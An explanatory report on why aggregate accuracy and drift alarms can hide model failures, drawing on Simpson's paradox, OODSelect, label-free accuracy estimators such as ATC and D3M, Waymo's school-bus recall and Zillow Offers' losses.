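### When the mix changes

The total can even rise while the model gets worse on every slice. Suppose a hailstorm brings the insurer many simple claims for broken car windows.

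| | Share in May | Accuracy in May | Share in June | Accuracy in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 50% | 96% | 80% | 95% |
| Complicated claims | 50% | 84% | 20% | 80% |
| All claims | 100% | 90% | 100% | 92% |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The model became less accurate on both kinds of claim, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points, weighted by the June shares. The shift towards easy claims raised it by 3.6 points. The dashboard shows only the net gain of 2 points, so the model appears to have improved.

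The insurer can remove the effect of the changing mix by weighting June's accuracies by May's shares. That gives 87.5%, a fall of 2.5 points. The correction works only for groups that the insurer records, so a shift between two kinds of claim that nobody distinguishes would still distort the total.

### Choosing a model by its average

Developers also use averages to choose which model to deploy. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data too. This finding, known as accuracy-on-the-line, seems to justify picking the model with the best average, and many researchers also took it as a sign that shortcuts seldom do much harm in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pattern holds throughout the shifted data or only on average.

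They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, using many different designs. For each model they recorded its accuracy on held-out familiar cases and which of the shifted cases it got right. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for the S shifted cases that make the following as low as possible:

corr(accuracy on familiar cases, accuracy on the S chosen cases)

The correlation is calculated across models and ranges from −1 to 1. When it is negative, models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on the chosen cases. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the total weight near S. A subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

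The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset and task | Shifted cases | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormality, in a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon: tumours in tissue slides, new hospital (no. 5) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
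| VLCS: objects, in a new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon: the same task, another new hospital (no. 4) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita: wild animals, at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS: objects, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the shifted chest X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones. Both can be true only if the models with better averages gained more on the other 16,433 images than they lost on the selected majority. For Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures.

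*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article (Jarvis, 2026), reports that some of the best X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The measurements support a slightly weaker claim. The models learned from four pooled collections of X-rays, not from one hospital, and a correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across many models, with plenty of exceptions. "Worst" also means worst relative to the other models, which doesn't show how many of those patients a model gets wrong. Still, a hospital that chooses the model with the best average could be choosing a worse one for most of its patients.

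OODSelect could pick any 55,000 of 71,433 images, so the reversal it found might reflect chance rather than a real group. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. The reversal appeared in the second set of models too, which should not happen if it came from quirks of the first. For the X-rays, it also persisted, though more weakly, when the two sets had different architectures. Random subsets of images kept the strong positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting hard or mislabelled cases.

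These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they are much weaker evidence that the subsets are groups anyone could use. Patients in one category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) made up 68% of the X-ray subset and 61% of the full set. That difference is small, though a subset containing three-quarters of the images can hardly differ much from the whole. When Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the subsets in words, the results were inconsistent. One description of VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". OODSelect also picks individual images and gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the group.

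It is also unclear how far the result applies to today's general-purpose models. Vision-language models without special training on these datasets showed no reversal on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included these public images, or both sets of images may have been equally unlike that data.

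### Easy questions, asked many times

A single accuracy figure for a language model averages over repeated attempts as well as over questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) separated the two in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four closely related easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

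The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model answers a question correctly in c of six tries, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that answers correctly five times out of six scores 83% on single tries but only 33% on this measure. The family score is the product of the results for its four questions.

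Some fall is inevitable when every answer must be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a run of 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The best models beat that figure because their errors cluster on a few questions. On average, Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. These figures are so close that almost all its errors must come from about 2% of the questions. It gets those wrong nearly every time, so asking again would not help a user.

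The errors also cluster by subject. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a smaller Google model, answered correctly on 92.5% of single tries. Its family score was 93.3% for mathematics and symbol manipulation but 47.9% for vision. An insurer looking for a model to inspect photographs of damage would learn little from the first two figures.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an older panel had failed. Individual volunteers working without tools correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each family, even after the researchers had removed those that people found hardest. The top models scored higher than that on a single try. The researchers didn't test whether volunteers could give 16 correct answers in a row, so the exam doesn't show that the best models are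 less consistent than people.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Overall, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers were estimated to have over the same distance in the same cities. During part of that period, its cars also repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off.

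Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The software already had a feature to stop cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. In October its engineers investigated a rise in these events and found the cause, and by November 17 the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

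People outside the company learned of the problem from a media report and school bus cameras. The report, about one car in Atlanta, prompted the regulator to open an investigation on October 17. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators wrote that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely already happened. The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus camera video. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 violations by November 20, an average of 1.5 a week.

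Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but the violations continued after the rollout ended. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in December, and that two or three more violations followed. By late January the district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026).

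At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus on January 12. The car then sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

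In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

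The crash statistics did not reveal this, partly because of dilution. One or two violations a week in Austin would be hard to see in two million miles of driving across all the cities. But the statistics also count only crashes, and the 12 citations in the recall filing involved none, so even a chart of crashes near school buses would have shown zero for them. Waymo breaks its record down by city and by type of crash, and the journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) uses 11 crash types, but an illegal pass that hits nobody fits none of them. Breaking the data down by group helps only if the metric covers the kind of failure that happens in that group. Waymo's engineers found the fault using a metric that did, the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses.

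The public record also doesn't show how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses, so the failure rate is unknown. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for each car's count. Nineteen violations would be a failure rate of 9.5% in 200 encounters, but about 0.1% in 20,000. Human drivers break this law too. In the January case, a Waymo and five other vehicles passed the bus, and the report describes those five as ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse around school buses, but the public documents don't show whether they are worse there.

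### False alarms and slices without names

The standard objection to charting accuracy for every slice is that, with enough tests, some will raise false alarms by chance. If the insurer tests 20 slices that have not changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. With 100 such slices, it should expect five false alarms every month. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The number of slices also grows quickly when fields are combined. A claim form with ten fields and five possible entries in each gives 50 slices by single fields, 1,125 by pairs of fields and 15,000 by triples.

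The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 slices, each test then has a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, and the squared sum in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to about 24. Detecting the drop from 90% to 40% then requires 32 claims per period in the slice instead of 11.

So the objection is weak when a slice's performance has collapsed, but much stronger when it has slipped. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 labelled claims from the slice if the insurer tests only that slice, and about 2,100 if it tests 1,000 slices. Very small slices also require large random samples. If a slice supplies 0.1% of claims, a sample needs about 32,000 claims to include 32 from that slice. An insurer with a modest budget for labels could reasonably monitor many slices for collapses, but would have to choose a few to monitor for gradual decline.

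No correction helps with a slice that nobody has thought to define. Waymo's later recalls suggest how specific such slices can be, though they are easy to name in hindsight. One recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Another, also filed with NHTSA, covers cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed.

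Tools such as Slice Finder and DivExplorer search for bad slices automatically, but Salaudeen and colleagues point out that they depend on recorded attributes or other grouping cues. OODSelect doesn't need these cues, but it requires labels for every case and hundreds or thousands of trained models, and its result is hard to put into words. Even a sensible category may be too broad. In one of the spatial-reasoning families in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions in the family test the same skill with small changes of detail, and together they received 11 wrong answers.

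## What drift alarms and label-free accuracy estimates can detect

Checking accuracy slice by slice requires correct answers (labels), which are often late or expensive. A drift alarm needs only the model's inputs or outputs, so it can run the same day. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, describes drift as a common stand-in for accuracy when labels are missing. Some newer methods estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data.

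### How a drift alarm works

A drift alarm compares a current window of data (the latest day, week or month) with a reference window (the training data, or a period when the model worked well). Software computes a distance between the two windows, usually for one field at a time, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

The usual distance in banking is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a field into k bins, such as age bands or policy types. If q_j is bin j's share of the reference window and p_j is its share of the current one, then

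PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so the index is zero only when all the shares match. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary thresholds. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. These rules of thumb don't account for the number of records or bins.

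Suppose the insurer records the policy type and puts the new policy in one bin and everything else in another. When the new policy grows from 0.1% to 1% of claims, the index is

(0.01 − 0.001) × ln(0.01/0.001) + (0.99 − 0.999) × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.02

So a tenfold growth produces an index of only a fifth of the lowest alarm value. The new policy has to make up about 3% of claims before the index reaches 0.1, and by then the model is getting 1,800 of these claims wrong every month. The hailstorm that raised the share of simple claims from 50% to 80% gives a PSI of 0.42, even though overall accuracy rose that month. The index depends on how many claims moved between bins, whether or not the model can handle them.

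A bin with no records in the reference window makes the index infinite. If the insurer's reference window ended before the launch, the first claim on the new policy would set off the alarm, unless the software adds a small constant to every bin or groups rare values as "other".

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits numerical fields such as the amount of a claim. For every amount, it compares the share of claims at or below that amount in the two windows, and takes the largest gap. It then calculates the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Operators often set the alarm to fire when this probability falls below 5%.

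With enough data, the test detects changes too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank has 100,000 customers in each window and the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a probability of 0.15%, which triggers the alarm, while the PSI for the same change is 0.0001. A test this sensitive would detect the new policy's growth among the insurer's 100,000 monthly claims, but it would also detect almost every other small change.

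With small batches, PSI has the opposite problem and raises false alarms. Even when nothing has changed, sampling variation alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/m for k bins and a batch of m records, provided the reference window is large. With ten bins and 50 records, that is 0.18. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift and set the PSI alarm at 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

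Singh also shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The KS test detected this on as many as 90% of the days, while MMD, which compares all the fields at once, rarely did with its default settings. Some of the results look unreliable. Singh writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it. The PSI result is more reliable because it follows from the formula.

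### Alarms without harm

Even a correctly detected shift may do no damage. In four datasets from *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), covering hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit default and census records, five standard detectors could all tell new data from old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Yet accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points in each, roughly the smallest fall that can be reliably distinguished from chance with 1,280 test cases. The insurer's half-point fall would also count as harmless by that standard, so these four datasets may also contain small groups on which the model fails.

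Staff who receive too many such alarms may stop paying attention. An operator can reduce the number by raising the threshold, but will then miss more real problems. No threshold helps detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Harm without an alarm

The example of the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels generalises to a short proof. Take any model f that chooses between two answers, and imagine two worlds in which the same inputs arrive equally often. In world A, the correct answer to every input x is f(x), so the model is always right. In world B, the correct answer is always the other one, so the model is always wrong. Let T be any number that software computes from n live inputs:

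T = t(x₁, …, xₙ)

The function t can use the model's predictions, its confidence, the training data and the outputs of a hundred other models. All of these depend only on the live inputs and on things that existed before they arrived. P(X) is the same in both worlds, so T has the same distribution in both. For any threshold c,

P_A(T > c) = P_B(T > c)

An alarm that goes off 5% of the time in world A therefore goes off 5% of the time in world B. Any label-free accuracy estimate is also the same in both worlds. The true accuracy is 100% in one and 0% in the other, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

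The same argument applies even if the worlds differ only in the correct answers to 1% of the inputs. The insurer is in this position when the claim form doesn't record the policy type. It can avoid the problem only by obtaining information that depends on the correct answers, such as the results of appeals, or by assuming something about how the world has changed.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general version that also covers shifts in the inputs. Suppose an operator knows both the old distribution P(X,Y) and the new P(X) exactly. Without further assumptions about the model, the operator can determine the model's accuracy on the new distribution only if this knowledge and any assumptions about the shift leave just one possible new P(Y|X). Therefore, no single method works for every kind of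 shift.

A medical example shows how much depends on the assumption. A model diagnoses a disease in every patient with a fever. In the old data, half the patients have the disease, and a fever occurs in 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't. So 60% of patients have a fever, and the model is right 80% of the time. The share of patients with a fever then rises to 78%.

- If this is covariate shift, a patient with a fever is as likely to have the disease as before, and so is a patient without one. The model's accuracy falls to 78%.
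- If this is label shift, the disease has become more common and its symptoms are the same. Accuracy rises to 86%.

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so the hospital can't tell whether its model has become better or worse without knowing which kind of shift has happened.

With the right assumption, though, accuracy can be estimated without new labels. Suppose the insurer records policy types and has labelled claims from when the new policy made up 0.1% of the total. If the correct answers haven't changed, it can count each new-policy claim in that data ten times, to match the new share of 1%, and give the other claims very slightly less weight. This technique, called importance weighting, gives the correct accuracy of 89.5%. It works because the reference data already contained the model's failures on the new policy. With only about 100 such claims in a month of reference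 data, the estimate would be rough.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If a classifier's confidence is 95% on half the claims and 85% on the rest, its estimated accuracy is 90%. This estimate is correct when the model is calibrated on the live data, but Garg and colleagues point out that this is seldom the case after a shift.

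Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs a weaker assumption. It works as follows.

1. Run the model on held-out labelled cases and measure its error rate, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold t that exactly 10% of those cases fall below.
3. Count the share of live cases below t. That share is the estimated error rate.

If 14% of this month's claims fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 86%. The method requires only that the share of claims below t equal the error rate on both the held-out and the live data, so some of those claims can be correct. A uniformly overconfident model can meet this condition, because the choice of t corrects for the overconfidence. In tests on image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

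The condition fails when the model makes new errors with ordinary confidence. If claims on the insurer's new policy look like any others, about 10% of them will still score below t. Even if the policy grew to half of all claims and true accuracy fell to 65%, ATC's estimate would remain 90%.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Other methods use several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on accuracy-on-the-line. It reports that when models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so an operator can fit the line to the agreement rates and then read off an accuracy. Suppose that, over many pairs of networks,

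agreement on live data = 1.2 × agreement on familiar data − 0.30

A network with 90% accuracy on familiar data should then have about 1.2 × 0.90 − 0.30 = 78% on the live data.

This assumes that the accuracies fall on a line and that this line matches the one for agreement. The operator can check whether the agreement rates fall on a line but, by the argument above, can't establish from unlabelled data that the accuracies do. *Agreement-on-the-Line* explicitly does not claim that the pattern is universal, and *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that even in simple models the two lines can have the same slope but different heights. The estimate would then be wrong by a constant amount.

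Shared shortcuts are a more serious danger. If a set of bird classifiers all rely on the background, they will agree on the wrong label for waterbirds over land. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement scores may even increase when predictions are consistently incorrect.

### D3M, an alarm based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) describes D3M, a three-stage alarm that should not go off for harmless shifts. D3M measures how strongly other plausible versions of the model could disagree with the deployed one about the live inputs, rather than estimating accuracy.

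1. Training. The last layer of the network outputs a normal distribution for each class's score in place of a single number. The deployed model's answer ȳ is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Calibration. The software picks m familiar inputs at random from held-out data and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from those distributions. For each set k, it computes the share of inputs on which the drawn answer ŷ differs from the deployed model's, and it keeps the largest share: φ = max over k of (1/m) × (number of inputs with ŷ ≠ ȳ). It does this 1,000 times to learn which values of φ are normal.
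3. Monitoring. The software computes φ for m live inputs in the same way. With a false-alarm rate of α = 10%, it raises an alarm when φ is at or above the 90th percentile of the calibration values.

Calibration and monitoring use no labels. Monitoring doesn't need the training data either, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records on every device.

The idea is closely related to underspecification, since a large φ is evidence that the training data don't determine the answers for the live inputs. If the inputs look different but every plausible version of the model gives the same answers, φ stays low and no alarm goes off.

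The theory behind D3M covers two-class problems and assumes that the correct answer to any given input never changes, which excludes concept shift. It also assumes that the model family can represent the correct rule. Under these assumptions, if the error rate really rises, at least one plausible function, the correct rule itself, disagrees with the deployed model more than before.

Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove the converse, that enough extra disagreement implies a real rise in errors. Their proof requires the disagreement between the deployed model f and some alternative h to grow by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the model's error rate on familiar data, and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between familiar and live inputs. Disagreement between f and h is itself an event, so its probability can grow by at most κ. The condition therefore can't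 hold once there is any shift, and the converse remains unproved. It is also false in general, because the deployed model may be right about unfamiliar inputs that another plausible version gets wrong. A D3M alarm is a reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that the model is failing.

The formal guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches every function with a low error rate on the training distribution. When no such function disagrees more on live inputs than on familiar ones, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. That term also grows with the complexity of the model family, so it may be too large to be useful for a big neural network. When disagreement has grown, the method detects it with high probability given enough live inputs, with one exception. If the deployed model was mediocre to begin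 with, the plausible functions may already disagree so much on familiar data that the live data can't exceed that level. Detection is then about as rare as false alarms, however many inputs arrive. The practical version only samples alternative functions and doesn't check that each one fits the training data.

On three benchmarks with known harmful shifts, D3M was about as good as the best alternatives. With 50 inputs per batch, it flagged 69% of batches for a heart-disease model moved to other hospitals, 74% for a slightly different set of photographs and 99% for tissue slides from a new hospital. Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains networks during monitoring, flagged 82%, 83% and 96%. With 200 inputs per batch, D3M flagged at least 99% in all three cases.

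These detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, but an operator has no labelled examples of future failures to tune on. The researchers also excluded runs with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more on familiar data, although an operator could do the same.

The hospital data are more realistic. They cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features each, and the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In the first test, the model was trained on older records and then run on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In the second, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then run on data with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its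 performance clearly fell, and all the methods flagged the drop.

The test over time is more impressive because D3M raised no alarm through several years of ordinary change in real hospitals. The other test replaces young adults with people over 85, a shift so large that it can't distinguish good alarms from mediocre ones. Neither test includes a small failing group. Because φ is a share of the whole batch, it dilutes such a group's failures as an average does. In a batch of 200 claims, about two would be on the insurer's new policy, and even total disagreement about both would raise φ by only one percentage point.

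### How well the estimates hold up

Most of these methods looked good in the papers that introduced them. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them under the same conditions, on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated and true accuracy and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order, and −1 means it reversed them. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

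The table shows a selection. The COTT method compares the model's predictions on the new data with the mix of correct answers in the old data.

| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: photographs with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++: objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
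| Waterbirds: waterbirds over land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert: X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods do very well on artificial damage such as blur and noise, which earlier papers mostly tested. They fail on the last three datasets, where a group is rare in training and a shortcut gives the wrong answer for that group. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will classify a blond man as "not blond" with high confidence, and the estimate counts this error as a correct prediction.

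COTT's strongly negative values probably have another cause as well. The test set for each of these groups contains only one class, so every bird in the Waterbirds group is a waterbird. COTT assumes that the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set, where only 23% of the birds are waterbirds. The predictions of a model that correctly labels every test bird "waterbird" differ more from that mix than those of a model that gets half of them wrong, so COTT ranks the better model lower.

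Yu and colleagues checked whether the methods failed only because every test example had the same correct answer. They ran five methods that don't depend on the mix of answers on one category at a time from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so having the same correct answer throughout a test set does not by itself make these methods fail. That supports their view that shortcuts are an important part of the problem, although PACS also differs in other ways from the three datasets where the methods failed.

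ODP-Bench measures how well a method ranks models, but an operator usually wants to know whether one model has become worse since last month. A method could rank 30 models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of every one. But a method that ranks models in nearly reverse order can hardly be reliable for any one of them. The failures also occur on the kind of group that an overall average hides, so an operator can't expect a label-free estimate to make up for missing slices.

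### Changed customers or a broken pipeline

The practitioners in the focus groups had trouble telling faults from holidays and sales campaigns. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), takes up this problem using the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people are listening less, and people who listen less are more likely to cancel. It may also drop because the software failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. Those subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before, but the model now treats them as inactive.

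Existing methods each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, as these researchers use it, assumes that the recorded values changed but the correct answers did not. The researchers simulated both problems and measured the error in each method's estimate of the F1 score. When behaviour had changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When the matching had failed, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. When both problems occurred together, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of only 0.06.

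Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on old data with known answers. If the age field is now missing for 60% of subscribers, the software blanks out ages in the old data at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then weights the old records so that fields the fault did not affect, such as country, match the current mix of subscribers. It runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known answers. Repeating the test with one fault undone estimates how much repairing it would help.

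Leest and colleagues tested this on 15 real datasets with simulated faults, using linear models, decision trees and neural networks. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Estimate | Twelve benchmark datasets | Streaming cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
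| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Counterfactual testing | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Counterfactual testing also had the smallest error in most of the other comparisons. An exception was the F1 score on loan defaults, where its error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change. In the main experiments, the method had perfect information about which faults had occurred. When four faults occurred at once and it had information about only some of them, its errors grew with the number of faults left out. To use the method, an operator needs a pipeline that logs failed matches, stale data and software versions. The study has not yet included a test on a real incident.

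The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring for the streaming service, with five faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. The size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the failure to match subscriber profiles affected a large share of records, but repairing it would have helped little, and a changed code for payment methods did more damage. In week 12, replacing stale listening data with fresh data would have lowered the F1 score.

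In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. Performance also fell without the simulated faults, and the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Cancellation may have become more likely among subscribers with the same values in the fields used for weighting, which the method assumes does not happen. A company relying on the estimate would have waited more than five weeks for the labels that revealed the drop.

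## When the true outcome arrives late, partially or altered by the model

The streaming service's labels arrived 37 days late, but they were correct and covered every subscriber. Many operators have worse labels. Outcomes may take months to appear, exist for only some cases, or change because of the model's predictions. The accuracy shown on a dashboard can then be misleading, even when it is broken down by slice.

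### Scores for old decisions

If a model makes n decisions a month and each outcome takes d months to arrive, about n × d decisions are always waiting for a score. Suppose the insurer learns that a decision was wrong only when an appeal ends four months later. September's accuracy figure then describes May's decisions. If the model makes 600 wrong decisions a month on the new policy, it will make 2,400 before the first month's errors reach the dashboard. If the policy is growing, it also made up a smaller share of claims in May than it does in September.

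Zillow, the US property website, had this problem on a large scale in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold houses, so a good offer depended on an accurate forecast of the resale price. On the company's Q3 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business had needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead. The target was an average return within 2% of break-even.

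In the second quarter of 2021 the return was 5.76% before interest, well above that range. House prices were rising fast, and the company was testing stronger offers to win more sellers. On Zillow's Q2 2021 earnings call, Barton predicted that returns would move towards the target in the second half of the year. Finance chief Allen Parker said the strong market behind much of the profit was temporary. Zillow bought 3,805 homes that quarter and 9,680 in the next, according to Michigan Public (2021).

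The next two quarters' results come from Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2*, a regulatory filing, and from the February 2022 shareholder letter by Zillow (2022).

| | Third quarter 2021 | Fourth quarter 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 8,353 |
| Average return per home sold, before interest | +$9,183 (+2.4%) | −$24,738 (−6.2%) |
| Average gross profit per home sold, under accounting rules | −$80,771 | +$1,714 |

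The third-quarter return of 2.4% was close to the target, which made the correction appear to be working, but it covered only homes sold during the quarter. Zillow had held those homes for 74 days on average, so it had bought most of them in the spring and early summer, before the buying surge. The return excluded the 9,790 homes Zillow still owned at the end of September, more than three times as many as it had sold that quarter.

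Gross profit moved in the opposite direction because accounting rules require a company to record a loss as soon as it expects to sell inventory for less than it cost. In the third quarter, Zillow wrote down the homes it still owned by $304 million, or about $31,000 each. The figure of −$80,771 per home sold is so low because it divides a loss on 9,790 unsold homes by only 3,032 sold ones. Zillow sold many of those 9,790 homes in the fourth quarter, but it had already recorded much of the loss, so gross profit was slightly positive.

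Zillow (2021) announced on November 2 that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It recorded $407.9 million in write-downs for the year, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*).

Zillow's executives knew in the summer that returns were outside the target range, said so publicly and acted on it. The quarter-end valuation then revealed the losses before most of the homes had sold. The company's documents therefore don't support the popular account that its algorithm drifted and nobody was monitoring it. Parker told investors that Zillow had decided to buy faster after a good first quarter, that its forecasts had lagged behind rising prices, and that price growth then slowed sharply. Barton said the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

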